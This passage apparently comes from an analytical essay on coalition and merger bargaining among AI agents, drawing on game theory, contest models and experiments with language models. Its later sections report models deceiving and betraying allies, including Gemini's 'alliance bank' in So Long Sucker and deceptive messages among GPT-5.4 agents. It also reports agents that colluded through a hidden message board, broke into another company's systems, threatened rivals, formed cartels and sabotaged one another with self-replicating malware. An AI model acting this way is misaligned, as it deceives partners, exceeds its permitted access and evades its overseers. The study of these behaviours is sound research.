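Externalities complicate the result. Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, prove that without externalities, agreements that change only with every signatory's consent eventually lead to an efficient outcome. With externalities, they find that this holds generally for three agents but has exceptions with four. Ray and Vohra describe a condition that is enough for efficiency with any number of agents, provided that the agents' strategies don't depend on past behaviour. The condition is that the full merger can give every agent at least as much as it gets under the current arrangement, whatever that arrangement is. Armando Gomes (2005) proved a related result under the same condition for coalitions that can only grow. The running example meets the condition, since 48 is more than P + o in every version so far.

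Ray and Vohra suggest that the condition should hold widely because a full merger could copy any other arrangement, as a company does when it sets up competing research groups. But they doubt that copying always works, since rivalry may produce effort or creativity that no contract can reproduce.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong when agents cannot pay each other. Agents A, B and C earn 6 each if they stay separate and nothing if all three merge. If A pairs with B or C, the partners earn 5 each and the outsider earns nothing. If B and C pair, they earn 10 each and A earns nothing. Suppose A and B are already partners. All three would earn more if they separated, but A refuses because B would then join C. B and C could solve this by paying A more than 5 to release B.

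Payments can also encourage agents to form harmful coalitions. Suppose any pair earns 5 each and leaves the third agent with nothing, while three separate agents earn 6 each. Without payments, no pair should form. But if agents can pay one another, two of them can form a pair and wait for the third to pay them to dissolve it. Ray and Vohra call such payments ransom. Gomes and Philippe Jehiel (2005) show that with random proposers this cycle continues indefinitely, because the pair can form again after it has been paid. An agreement that also barred the pair from forming again would end the cycle.

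With four agents, the full merger can fail even without externalities. Suppose agents 1 and 2 earn 1 as a pair, agents 3 and 4 earn 1 as a pair, and all four together would earn 3. Ray and Vohra describe an equilibrium in which the two pairs form and never combine, because whoever receives a proposal refuses it and demands the whole remaining gain. They note that this deadlock is fragile and breaks if each agent prefers to help others when doing so doesn't reduce its own payoff. In experiments they cite, people sometimes even gave up some of their own money to raise the group's total.

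But people who dislike unequal splits might turn down C's 13.3 if they saw that another agent would get 18.7, even though refusing would leave them with 10. Some participants in Lindqvist and Stennek's merger experiment seemed to dislike unequal splits.

Competition between coalition leaders can also prevent a full merger. The economist Eric Maskin analysed a procedure in which agents join the talks one by one and leaders bid for them. With three agents and no positive externalities, everyone merges. De Clippel and Serrano's *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (2008) gives a case with four agents where this fails. All four could earn 120 together, but b gets c for nothing and their pair earns 100, while a pays 1 for d and their pair earns 10. Agent a doesn't bid for c because b would then win d, leaving a with less than the 9 it gets by pairing with d. Agent a can't afford to sign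 everyone either, because b would demand 100 and c at least 29, which together exceed 120. The two pairs could gain the missing 10 by merging afterwards, but in this procedure the talks end when the last agent has joined.

Agreements that expire can also keep a full merger from lasting. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, three agents earn 12 each if they all merge and 6 each if they all stay separate. If one leaves the merger, it gets 16 and the other two get 7 each. Suppose agreements last one period. After one agent leaves, the other two split up in the next period, and all three merge again in the period after that. The leaver gets 22 over the first two periods instead of the 24 it would get by staying, so a patient agent stays. If leaving pays 19 instead of 16, the leaver gets 25 over those periods. The agents then merge, split and merge again forever, averaging about 9.7 each per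 period.

### AI agents and the size of the universe

If AI agents can coordinate as easily as Dai expects, they may come closer than firms or countries to meeting the conditions of the Coase theorem. One participant in the discussion with Ngo concluded that two merging AIs would waste nothing.

Ngo replied that avoiding all waste may require putting one party in charge. Two spouses who decide separately will sometimes work against each other. They could avoid this by making one of them a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. Few people would agree to this, because the dictator could later ignore those wishes. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. A joint successor with a verified compromise goal would remove this risk, but only for agents whose goals others can read.

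If AIs can exchange offers within milliseconds, they lose almost nothing by waiting another round, so their discount factor per round is far above Okada's thresholds. In his game, they would then reach the full merger in steps, and whoever moves first would earn a rent. Slow human negotiators would have more reason to settle everything in a single deal.

Whether a large universe makes such bargaining safer, as Ngo hopes, depends on how much agents value extra resources. If every number in the running example is multiplied by a billion, C gets 15 billion instead of the 16 billion it could have had. If C values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much to it, its loss is a billion times larger than before. If its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, the loss is the same as before. C would hardly notice the loss only if 15 billion already made it nearly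 as satisfied as it could ever be.

A large universe also doesn't guarantee that C has much to offer. The gain from including C is V − P − o, which depends on what C adds. If A and B could settle distant galaxies just as quickly without C, the number of galaxies would give them no reason to share.

Ngo also suggests what he calls the generational contract, under which powerful agents should keep spending some resources on the values of their weaker predecessors. Suppose each generation of agents controls ten times as much as the one before and gives a tenth of its resources to its predecessor. A generation with 100 gives away 10 and later receives 100 from a successor with 1,000. Each generation therefore receives ten times what it gives, provided it has a successor willing to keep the contract.

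A successor gets nothing back from its predecessor, so it has a selfish reason to compensate its predecessor only if it expects the next generation to do the same for it. The last generation cannot expect this, and a full merger might be the last generation, since it would leave no rival to succeed it. Ngo only roughly outlines the decision theory that would persuade even agents with simple goals to compensate their predecessors. He adds that if the agents alive at any time face a destructive conflict with simpler future agents, they should all do something else instead. To do so, they would have to act together before the simpler agents exist.

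## Whether a merger harms or helps the agents left out

The four views disagree about late joiners partly because they assume different values for o, the amount C earns alone once A and B have merged. The merger lowers what C earns alone in the trade model and raises it in a cartel. Contest models, in which agents fight over a prize, make it possible to calculate o, which depends on how much stronger two agents become by merging.

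### When each agent fights with what it has

Suppose A, B and C fight over a prize worth 1. Each has one unit of resources with no other use, so each uses all of it. An agent's chance of winning is its resources raised to a power m, divided by the sum of that quantity over all parties. The higher m is, the more a lead in resources counts. An agent with twice its rival's resources is twice as likely to win as the rival if m = 1, four times as likely if m = 2, and only about 1.4 times as likely if m = 0.5.

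While the three are separate, each wins a third of the time for any m. When A and B merge, their successor has two units, which count as 2^m, so C's chance of winning is 1/(2^m + 1).

| m | Merged pair wins | Each member's half of that | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The dividing line at m = 1 also holds for unequal agents. If A, B and C have resources a, b and c, C faces a^m + b^m before A and B merge and (a + b)^m afterward, which is larger if m is above 1 and smaller if m is below 1. In the limit of large m, the stronger side always wins, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues when removal requires a simple majority.

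Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that two of three players with fixed resources will ally against the third if and only if the contest has increasing returns, which in the formula used here means m > 1. This holds even if the allies must fight each other for the prize after winning. Allying multiplies A's and B's chances by the same factor, which is above 1 exactly when (a + b)^m > a^m + b^m.

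Skaperdas also found that weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. Take m = 2 and agents with resources of 3, 4 and 5, where allies fight each other after winning:

| Alliance | Agent 3 wins the prize | Agent 4 wins the prize | Agent 5 wins the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| 3 and 4 | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| 3 and 5 | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| 4 and 5 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Agents 3 and 4 each prefer the other as an ally, so the strongest agent is left out.

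With m = 2 and equal resources, the outsider, C, is exploited in both senses, because its chance of winning drops from a third to a fifth. Later bargaining cannot reverse this. Fighting uses up nothing in this model, so the pair and C would gain nothing from a full merger.

### When fighting is costly

Now suppose that agents choose how much to spend on the fight and lose whatever they spend. In a lottery contest, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as if each unit bought one ticket. If an agent spends x and all of them together spend X, its expected payoff is x/X − x. Spending a little more raises its chance at the rate (X − x)/X², and it stops when this equals the cost of 1. With n equal agents, X is nx, so each spends (n − 1)/n² and gets

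1/n − (n − 1)/n² = 1/n².

Three separate agents therefore spend 2/9 each and have a payoff of 1/9 each. If A and B merge into one agent that fights no better than C, two contestants remain. Each spends 1/4 and has a payoff of 1/4, and A and B split the merged agent's payoff into 1/8 each. All three are better off because total spending falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but C's payoff more than doubles while A's and B's rise by 12.5%.

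If the pair and C then agree to merge fully and stop fighting, the equal split gives C 1/2 and A and B 1/4 each, the same shares as in the joint-bargaining paradox.

A merger of two agents benefits its members only if there are at most three agents in total. With four equal agents, each gets 1/16 when all are separate. If two merge, they get 1/18 each and the two outsiders get 1/9 each, so every agent would rather the others merge.

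This calculation gives the merged agent no advantage from having two agents' resources. Suppose instead that each unit it spends counts as much as k units of C's spending. Both sides then spend k/(1 + k)², C wins with probability 1/(1 + k), and the payoffs are

- C: 1/(1 + k)²
- the merged pair: k²/(1 + k)².

At k = 1, these are the quarters worked out above. At k = 2, C gets 1/9, the same as before the merger. At k = 3, C gets only 1/16, while A and B get 0.28 each.

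The contest with fixed resources has the same threshold, but there the pair counts as 2^m, which is more than 2 when m is above 1. In both contests, C loses from the merger if the pair fights more than twice as well as a single agent, and gains if it fights less than twice as well.

### Allies that must later fight each other

Two agents may act together without merging. Each then chooses its own spending and hopes that its partner will do most of the work. They may also have to fight each other for the prize once they have won. The table compares these arrangements in a lottery contest for a prize of 450:

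| Arrangement | A and B each | C |
|---|---|---|
| All three fight separately | 50 | 50 |
| A and B merge into one agent | 56 | 113 |
| A and B ally and will split the prize equally | 50 | 200 |
| A and B ally and will fight over the prize | 13.5 | 288 |

C does better when A and B will have to fight each other over the prize than when they will split it. If they will split it, winning is worth 225 to each of them, half of what it is worth to C. Together they spend 50, while C spends 100 and wins two thirds of the time. If they will have to fight over it, each expects to spend 112.5 on that second fight, so winning the first is worth only 225 − 112.5 = 112.5 to each. Together they then spend 18, while C spends 72 and wins 80% of the time.

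Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, found that an alliance can hurt its members and help the outsider in a model where the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. With three equal players and a prize of 1, each player gets 0.222 if all fight separately. If two ally and will later fight each other, each ally gets 0.151 and the outsider gets about 0.41. Each ally puts less than half as much effort into the contest against the outsider as it would have alone.

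They also calculated the payoffs for other distributions of strength. They found none in which both potential partners preferred the alliance, and the player facing the alliance always gained. This contradicts Skaperdas's result, and they attribute the difference to his assumption that effort is fixed. When allies can choose how hard to fight, each is tempted to leave the fighting to the other, which can eliminate the advantage of combining.

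In a version where the two allies partly value each other's preferred outcome, they still do worse by allying, but the loss shrinks to zero as their preferences converge.

The result depends on the pair remaining two separate agents. If the two merged and could still divide the work, each would get about 0.23, slightly more than by fighting alone, and the outsider would get about 0.29. Esteban and Sákovics describe earlier work in which alliances could also form if the members could divide the spoils without fighting, at least when the third player was much weaker than the two together. An outsider could face either case, because some AI agents might be able to merge fully while others could only form alliances.

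Garfinkel (2004) argues that alliances may form even without increasing returns and that the free-rider problem may itself be a source of benefit. Esteban and Sákovics report that in an earlier version of her model, alliances formed only in large economies.

### Brothers in arms

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, tested whether people behave as these models predict. An earlier working paper by Ke and colleagues describes an experiment with 240 students in Munich, and its results differ from the published ones.

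In most sessions, two allies competed against a lone player for a prize of 450 tokens over twelve rounds. Each player chose to spend between 0 and 250 tokens, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner with the odds of a lottery contest. If the allies won, they split the prize equally in some sessions and fought a second contest for all of it in others. In a separate session, pairs of students with no shared history fought the same two-player contest.

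When allies split the prize, each spent about 74 tokens in the last six rounds, and the lone player spent about 137. Together, the allies spent about three times what the model predicts and slightly more than the lone player. At these average amounts, the lone player would win 48% of the time and earn about 80 tokens a round, compared with about 43 for each ally. The lone player would do better, as the model predicts, but by a much smaller margin.

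In the working paper, allies spent about as much when they expected to fight each other later as when they would split the prize. In the second contest, former allies together spent 76% of the prize on fighting each other and strangers spent 80%, which was not a significant difference. The model predicts 50%.

The published article reports that former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did, and that expecting this fight weakened the alliance against its enemy. *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (Max Planck Society, 2012) reports that allies together spent only half as much as the lone player, the ratio the model predicts, even when they knew they would split the prize peacefully. The published results carry more weight, but the disagreement leaves the size of the free-rider problem uncertain. Having fought on the same side did not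 make the allies gentler with each other in either version.

The working paper's experiment can't show directly whether an alliance helps the outsider, because no session had three players fighting separately. The comparison instead uses the 50 tokens that theory predicts each would get in that case, but people in such contests usually spend more than predicted.

In a follow-up, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), 282 students chose whether to split the prize or fight over it. An equal split gave each ally 225 tokens, while a fight gave each an expected 112.5 in theory. Those who fought spent an average of 165 each, which left them an expected 60.

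In another version, a peaceful split gave one ally 70% of the prize and the other 30%. Even the smaller share, 135 tokens, was worth more than a fight. Students offered that share still tended to choose the fight, and allies who expected this spent less against the common enemy. Allies also fought each other more often and spent more when they had contributed unequally to the victory. Peace was no more likely when allies could say beforehand, without committing themselves, whether they meant to share.

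An unequal bargain inside a coalition can thus help the outsider. The evidence comes from students, who resented small shares. An alliance of AI agents that did the same would be a weaker opponent for the outsider, but agents that cared only about their own expected payoff would have accepted the 30% share.

### Whether a pooled lead would be decisive among AI agents

Whether a contest among AI agents is better modeled with fixed resources or costly effort depends on how large the prize is compared with what the agents own. Suppose three equal agents compete in a lottery contest, each with resources worth less than a ninth of the prize. Each spends everything, because another unit of spending would raise its expected winnings by more than one unit. They still spend everything after two of them merge, so total spending and the outsider's expected payoff stay the same.

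Agents competing for control of the long-term future could be in this position, since the future might be worth far more to them than their current computers and money. Outsiders would then no longer benefit from less fighting, and the effect of a merger would depend on m. Agents competing over something smaller, such as a market, would have good reason to hold some resources back, and an outsider could gain when its rivals merged.

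The value of m for AI agents is unknown. The contest models discussed here assume m or its equivalent, and the experiments fix the odds by design, so neither provides an estimate. Standard test scores don't provide one either, because they measure how well a system performs a set task, whereas m concerns how often a better-equipped system beats an opponent.

One could estimate m by having copies of the same AI compete with different amounts of computing power, for instance with one attacking a computer network and the other defending it. If the copy with twice as much computing power wins two thirds of the time, m is 1, and if it wins four fifths of the time, m is 2. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, m = 1 corresponds to a gain of about 120 points for each doubling of resources. The tests would have to cover several kinds of conflict, because a lead in resources that decides a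 cyberattack may matter little in a war of attrition or a competition for political support.

Diminishing returns to computing power would not be enough to protect outsiders if small leads in capability greatly improved the odds of winning. Suppose that doubling an AI's computing power makes it only 1.3 times as capable. If the odds of winning were proportional to capability, m would be about 0.4 and C would win 43% of the time against a merged pair. If the odds rose with the cube of capability, the merged pair would be about 2.2 times as likely to win as C, and C would win 31% of the time.

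AI agents may also gain from merging in ways beyond combining their computing power. If A is good at finding weaknesses in software and B controls the machines needed to exploit them, their successor may be far more than twice as effective as either. Two copies of the same system would have the same skills, so they would gain only from having more resources.

With many agents, a single small merger affects each outsider less. If ten equal agents compete and m is 2, a merger of two lowers each outsider's chance of winning from 10% to 8.3%. A merger of five lowers it to 3.3%, and a merger of nine to 1.2%. The harm to outsiders grows with the coalition, so the coalition can recruit later joiners by offering them little.

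### Whether outsiders can use what a coalition produces

So far the loser has received nothing. But a coalition of AIs may make discoveries that others can copy, or sell goods that others want. Suppose that with m = 2 the winner produces something worth 1 to itself, and each loser can use a share s of it without taking anything from the winner. Before any merger, C expects 1/3 + (2/3)s. After A and B merge, they win four fifths of the time. If they then produce G instead of 1 because they work better together, C expects 1/5 + (4/5)sG.

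| Share of the output that losers can use | Output G at which C breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 10% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.17 |

If C can use half of what the coalition makes, a modest gain in output makes up for C's lower chance of winning. If C can use a tenth, the coalition must produce two and a half times as much. If C can use none of it, a gain in output helps C only if the coalition chooses to share.

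An outsider may also copy what makes the coalition strong. In the contest with costly effort, C's payoff fell from 1/9 to 1/16 when the pair fought three times as well as a single agent. If C can copy enough of the pair's methods to fight twice as well as before, the pair's advantage shrinks to 1.5 to 1 and C gets 0.16, more than the 1/9 it got before the merger. Methods are easier to copy than computing power, so a coalition threatens outsiders more when its lead comes from hardware or from methods it can keep secret.

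## Whether coalition members keep their promises

Coalition members gain little from an advantage over outsiders if they use it against one another. The models in which every agent ends up in the merger assume that a signed deal holds until all signatories agree to change it. The ruling-coalition model, in which members remove one another, assumes that agents break any promise once they would gain by breaking it.

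Before joining, C has to consider whether its partners will keep their promises. In the running example with P = 34 and o = 4, C gets 9 in the full merger and 4 outside it. Suppose C cares only about its average payoff, and its partners might later throw it out with nothing. It still joins if the chance of betrayal is below 5/9, or about 56%. With P = 28 and no externality, C would get 15 by joining and 10 by staying out, so it would join only if the chance were below a third. So an outsider that the first merger has already harmed will accept a less reliable promise.

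Researchers have begun to study how reliably AI agents keep their promises by having language models play games in which they need allies but can betray them.

### A game that only one player can win

One such game is So Long Sucker, which Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented in 1950. De Carufel and Jerade (2024), in *So Long Sucker*, set out its rules. In Nash's version, each of four players starts with seven chips of their own colour, and play goes as follows:

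1. The player whose turn it is places a chip, either to start a new pile or on top of an existing one.
2. If the chip has the same colour as the one beneath it, the player of that colour captures the pile, discards at least one of its chips, keeps the rest and moves next.
3. Otherwise, the player who has just moved chooses who goes next from the players whose colours are not in that pile. If the pile contains all four colours, the turn goes to the player whose topmost chip lies lowest.
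4. A player who has the turn but no chips is out of the game, unless somebody donates a chip.

The last player left wins, even with no chips. Players may make deals only in front of everyone and only about the current game, and nothing enforces these deals.

According to De Carufel and Jerade, a player can be sure of capturing a pile only by making a deal. In one of their examples, it is Yellow's turn and Yellow is short of chips. Red asks Yellow to place a blue chip on an empty pile and pass the turn to Red. Red can then capture another pile that contains a yellow chip, and promises to give that chip to Yellow. Yellow has to help first, and once Red has captured the pile, only Red's promise obliges it to give Yellow the chip.

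Players can keep small deals like this, since they may want the same partner again. But no alliance in So Long Sucker can last to the end, because after two allies eliminate the other two players, one of them must still be eliminated. They can't split the victory, and the rules forbid compensation outside the game. In the ruling-coalition model, by contrast, three agents can be safe together because they can divide the prize.

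Scoring affects whether players stay loyal. In another version, developed at Hofstra University, the first player out scores 1, the second 2, the third 3 and the winner 4. A weak player then has a reason to stay loyal to a stronger ally even if it expects to lose to that ally at the end, because coming second is better than coming third. If only the winner scores, the weak player gains nothing by staying loyal.

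De Carufel and Jerade also work out when one of the last two players can force a win if only those two players' colours remain. A player who can calculate this far ahead knows whether helping to eliminate a third player will lead to a final it can win. Agent 10 in the ruling-coalition model reasons the same way when it refuses to help remove agent 20.

### Learning agents before 2025

Computer scientists studied cooperation among programs long before language models could negotiate. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* traces this work back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments between programs in 1980. Later studies used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In 2022, researchers at Meta combined a language model with strategic planning to achieve human-level play in Diplomacy,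 a board game in which players negotiate alliances.

Sharan and Adak (2024) trained agents on a version of So Long Sucker without negotiation in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*. The three kinds of learning agent earned average rewards of 102 to 108 out of a maximum of about 200, compared with about −9 for random play. They needed around 2,000 games to reach a steady level and still made occasional illegal moves.

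The agents were rewarded for legal moves, with larger rewards for earlier ones. By Sharan and Adak's formula, a game of average length would earn about 190 if every move were legal, regardless of who won or who helped whom. The scores therefore mainly measure how well the agents had learned the rules, and don't show that they had learned to form or break alliances.

### Four language models and the alliance bank

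For *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, four language models played 162 games of So Long Sucker against one another in January 2026. They were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The models made 15,736 decisions and sent 4,768 messages. They could also record private thoughts that the other players didn't see.

The author varied the number of chips, and with it the length of the game:

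| Chips per player | Typical length | GPT-OSS wins | Gemini wins | Other two models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 turns | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 7 | 54 turns | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Gemini won almost all the long games, but in the short ones it won much less often than the quarter of games expected by chance. The author attributes this to luck mattering more in short games, while manipulation has time to work in long ones.

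In one recurring manipulation, Gemini offered to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping and called the arrangement an alliance bank. It promised to return the chips once the board was clear, and later announced that the bank had closed. A player with no chips needs donations to survive, so whoever runs the bank decides whether its depositors stay in the game. The depositors are in the same position as an agent that hands over its resources first in a merger, before a working successor exists to protect it.

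In terms of the four views, the victims were coalition members. They lost because they trusted an ally with their resources, and when they joined made no difference.

The author also found 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted what it said publicly, about one for every 45 messages. In one, Gemini privately planned to join Blue in eliminating Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly inviting Yellow to cooperate. The count misses deceptions that a model didn't write down. GPT-OSS never used the private channel in 146 games, and the author concludes that it made and broke promises without keeping track of the truth. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model can reason without using that channel.

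When four copies of Gemini played one another in 16 further games, the alliance bank no longer appeared. The copies instead talked about a rotation in which they took turns fairly, mentioning it 377 times, or about 24 times per game. Each won about a quarter of the games.

The author takes this as evidence that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. The change in its messages supports that reading, but the even win rates don't, because four copies of the same model should win about equally often even if they constantly betray one another. The rotation also can't have lasted to the end of any game, since every game had to end with one copy outlasting the other three.

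### Objections to the test

The author published the study on a website and in forum posts, without peer review. The code is public, and the author invited criticism of the method, which readers gave under the author's LessWrong post, *So Long Sucker*.

One reader objected that the models were too unevenly matched, since two of the four won none of the long games. The same reader played against Kimi and found that it kept losing track of who held which chips, and that it described players as eliminated when everyone was still in. The author agreed that Kimi had struggled with this, and said that cost had prevented a broader tournament. Gemini may therefore have won many of the long games by following the board better than the others, not by being better at betrayal.

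The bank can explain only some of the wins. Gemini mentioned it 23 times in its 146 games against other models, so it appeared under that name in at most 23 of them. The author doesn't report how often a bank came before a win.

The study also counts 237 "gaslighting" phrases, meant to make opponents doubt what they have correctly seen. The count covers four stock expressions, including "obviously" and "as promised", which players can use honestly. Gemini told opponents 36 times that they were hallucinating, and some of those remarks may have been true if they were addressed to Kimi.

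A different objection is that So Long Sucker rewards betrayal by design, so a model that betrays its allies may only be playing well. That doesn't show it would turn on its partners in a merger that earned more by staying together. Another reader pointed out that betrayal doesn't require deception. A player could openly offer a deal with a stated chance of betrayal, and good players might never lie early in the game or believe anyone late in it.

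That suggestion resembles the weighted coin toss that two AIs could use to decide which goal their successor adopts. Two allies in So Long Sucker could agree to toss a coin for the victory once they had eliminated the others. Each would win half the time, but the loser of the toss would have to give up a game it might still win, so it would have an incentive to break the agreement. If the agreement were binding, the alliance would be an ordinary merger.

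It is also unclear whether people would behave as the models did. The author found no research on how the length of the game affects when people betray their allies. The closest comparison they knew of was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where researchers have studied how behaviour changes as the end approaches. In the experiments with human allies, students often fought each other over a prize they could have split, so people can also be willing to turn on their partners.

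### When the losers choose the winner

A 2025 game for language models makes betrayal riskier. In *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, models speak in public, form alliances in private chats and vote one another out, with extra statements and votes to break ties. The last two players make their case to a jury, which votes for the winner.

If the jurors are players who have already lost, as in the television shows that use this format, those whom a finalist betrayed can take revenge. A player therefore does best by removing its rivals without making enemies of them, which gives it some reason to keep its promises even though nobody enforces them. Similarly, in Egorov and Sonin's power struggles, spared losers can return, so winners have to consider how they treat them.

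The benchmark ranks the models by a skill rating based on the results. A high rating shows that a model survives votes and wins over juries, but not whether it kept its promises, because a model could earn that rating either by staying loyal to its allies or by betraying them carefully.

### Coalitions of language models that share their earnings

Guo, Wu and Yiu (April 2026) tested a setting without a single winner in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*. Agents running on GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 sorted themselves into groups in 2,400 episodes. Each agent belongs to one group and receives an equal share of what that group earns. Guo and colleagues call a grouping Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to move to another group or be alone.

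With ordinary prompts, 41.8% of the groupings were stable, compared with 58.4% when the prompt asked the agents to reason step by step and 73.2% when it led them through five steps of reasoning about coalitions. A simple matching rule that always took the best immediate option reached 52.1%.

To calculate a group's earnings, Guo and colleagues give each agent a score in skills such as mathematics and logic. They take the group's best score in each skill, average these, and subtract a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a group of k agents. One of their examples has three agents, and the same formula gives what each would earn alone:

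| Grouping | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 together | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Full merger | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Guo and colleagues use the example to show that a pair can earn more per member than the full merger. But every agent in the example earns the most by staying alone. Under the formula, the best member of any group would do better alone, because the group's skill per member can never exceed that member's skill, while the cost per member rises with the group's size. If the experiments used the formula unchanged, the only grouping that could be stable is the one in which every agent stays alone.

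In the study, the models' choices became nearly random when the difference in payoff was less than about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3. In the example, agents 1 and 2 each lose about 0.2 by pairing, so GPT-4 agents should usually notice the mistake, but Llama-3 agents often would not.

Guo and colleagues argue that consistency matters more for stability than perfect judgment. An agent can be part of a stable arrangement even if it always prefers the same inferior group, but it will upset any arrangement if it changes its answer each time someone asks. If a grouping depends on five close decisions and the agents answer each consistently 90% of the time, all five answers hold only 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. The ruling-coalition model assumes that agents can predict one another's choices, so if they make close comparisons this unreliably, its coalitions are less safe than it implies.

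The agents in this study don't negotiate over shares or promise anything. An agent can leave its group, but nobody can expel it or gain by seizing what it has. The setup is therefore closer to Bloch's cartels, but it has no externalities and treats everyone in a group alike, so it can't show whether agents that join late get worse terms. GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models might compare coalitions much more accurately.

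### Deception without a prompt to deceive

The models in the So Long Sucker study were told to play a game that requires betrayal. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks how much of the deception in such tests comes from the way researchers set them up. Shi and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where the agents gathered resources and could talk freely. The agents' goals were written as a story, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. They collected 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round, under three mixtures of goals.

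| Goals of the agents | Share of messages that were deceptive |
|---|---|
| Fully aligned | 28.65% |
| Mixed | 19.31% |
| Competitive | 21.65% |

Agents with aligned goals deceived one another the most, partly because competitive agents stopped talking and hoarded resources, so they had fewer occasions to lie. For example, if aligned agents used 90 of 100 chances to speak and competitive agents used 40, then at the measured rates of deception per message, aligned agents would send about 26 deceptive messages and competitive agents about 9. Shi and colleagues found a much larger gap in deception per opportunity than per message.

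The researchers also compared agents' private plans with their messages. Among aligned agents, rounds with impulsive deception outnumbered premeditated ones by about four to one, and among competitive agents the ratio was roughly reversed. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, the agents sent no deceptive messages, because they planned to keep something back. As the settlement's resources ran down, invented claims were two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones.

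The result for aligned agents matters for mergers because it suggests that a shared goal isn't enough to make agents honest with one another. But a language model's impulsive false claims may be mistakes rather than lies, which would weaken this evidence and call for different safeguards. The evidence is also limited to agents running on one model in one simulated world.

The competitive agents' silence may matter more. An agent that hides a resource before a merger doesn't break a promise, but it can leave its partners in the position of agents 3 and 4 when agent 5 turned out to be stronger than they thought. A test that counts only false statements would rate that agent as honest.

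*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports tribalism among agents competing for a limited resource, and finds that stronger models can make the outcome worse for the group. It also cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which agents with similar training tended to converge on correlated strategies in negotiations. The Gemini copies' rotation fits that pattern. Agents with the same training may therefore trust one another more easily, and may form coalitions together before they form any that include a differently trained agent.

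### Agents that coordinated without being asked

Groups of AI agents have also formed outside such games. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviewed several cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing set up a hidden message board, shared methods of attack on it and broke into another company's systems. Some reasoned that they should continue because others were. In another, separate copies of an Anthropic model coordinated through public code repositories while the UK AI Security Institute was testing them. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate in either case.

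Anderson thinks agents are most likely to seek help when a task is too hard to do alone, and in the OpenAI case they seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck. Such difficulty is also a reason to merge. But the incidents show only that groups form, not that the first members set harsher terms for agents that came later. The first members had little reason to do so, since the agents wanted much the same thing and an agent that shares a method of attack can still use it.

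OpenAI believes these agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. If so, they might accept whatever a group offers without bargaining. An agent that drops its own task for the group's has in effect joined on terms that give its original goal no weight. The first members wouldn't have to threaten it or worsen its outside option to get it to accept.

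Other training may have the opposite effect. Anderson reports that Anthropic's Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model. How well agents keep their promises may therefore vary between versions of a model, so it is risky to generalise from a test of one version.

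In a further experiment, Anthropic gave agents working on the same software project conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. They couldn't all succeed, but they could have tossed a coin to give each side a chance without a fight. The bargaining models assume that agents look for such deals, but these agents often did not.

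### What the experiments leave untested

These agents could not merge. They could promise to act together, but each kept its own goal and could break its promise. So no study has compared deals that hold with deals that don't, the two conditions that separate the models, in the same coalition game.

*Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* studies language-model agents with aids to cooperation such as contracts and mediators. Its games include the Trust Game, in which one player hands over money hoping the other will return some, and the Public Goods Game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. These games can show whether a contract makes agents cooperate, but showing whom a contract hurts also requires a game in which some agents can sign one without the rest.

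Researchers could run a simple experiment based on the ruling-coalition model, in which agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 play the removal game twice, once with enforceable promises and once without. The model predicts that the strongest agent loses its place only when promises are enforceable. If language models behaved this way, enforcement would leave that agent with nothing. If they kept their promises without enforcement, the strongest agent could lose its place in both games.

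Researchers could also imitate a merger with current models. Two agents could write joint instructions for a new agent, transfer everything they own to it and leave the game. Both could read the instructions before agreeing, but they would still have to trust the new agent to follow them. Merging AIs would have the same problem if they couldn't read each other's goals. Researchers could then let one agent change its stated goals before the other inspects them, and test whether it exaggerates them to get a larger share, as Ngo expects.

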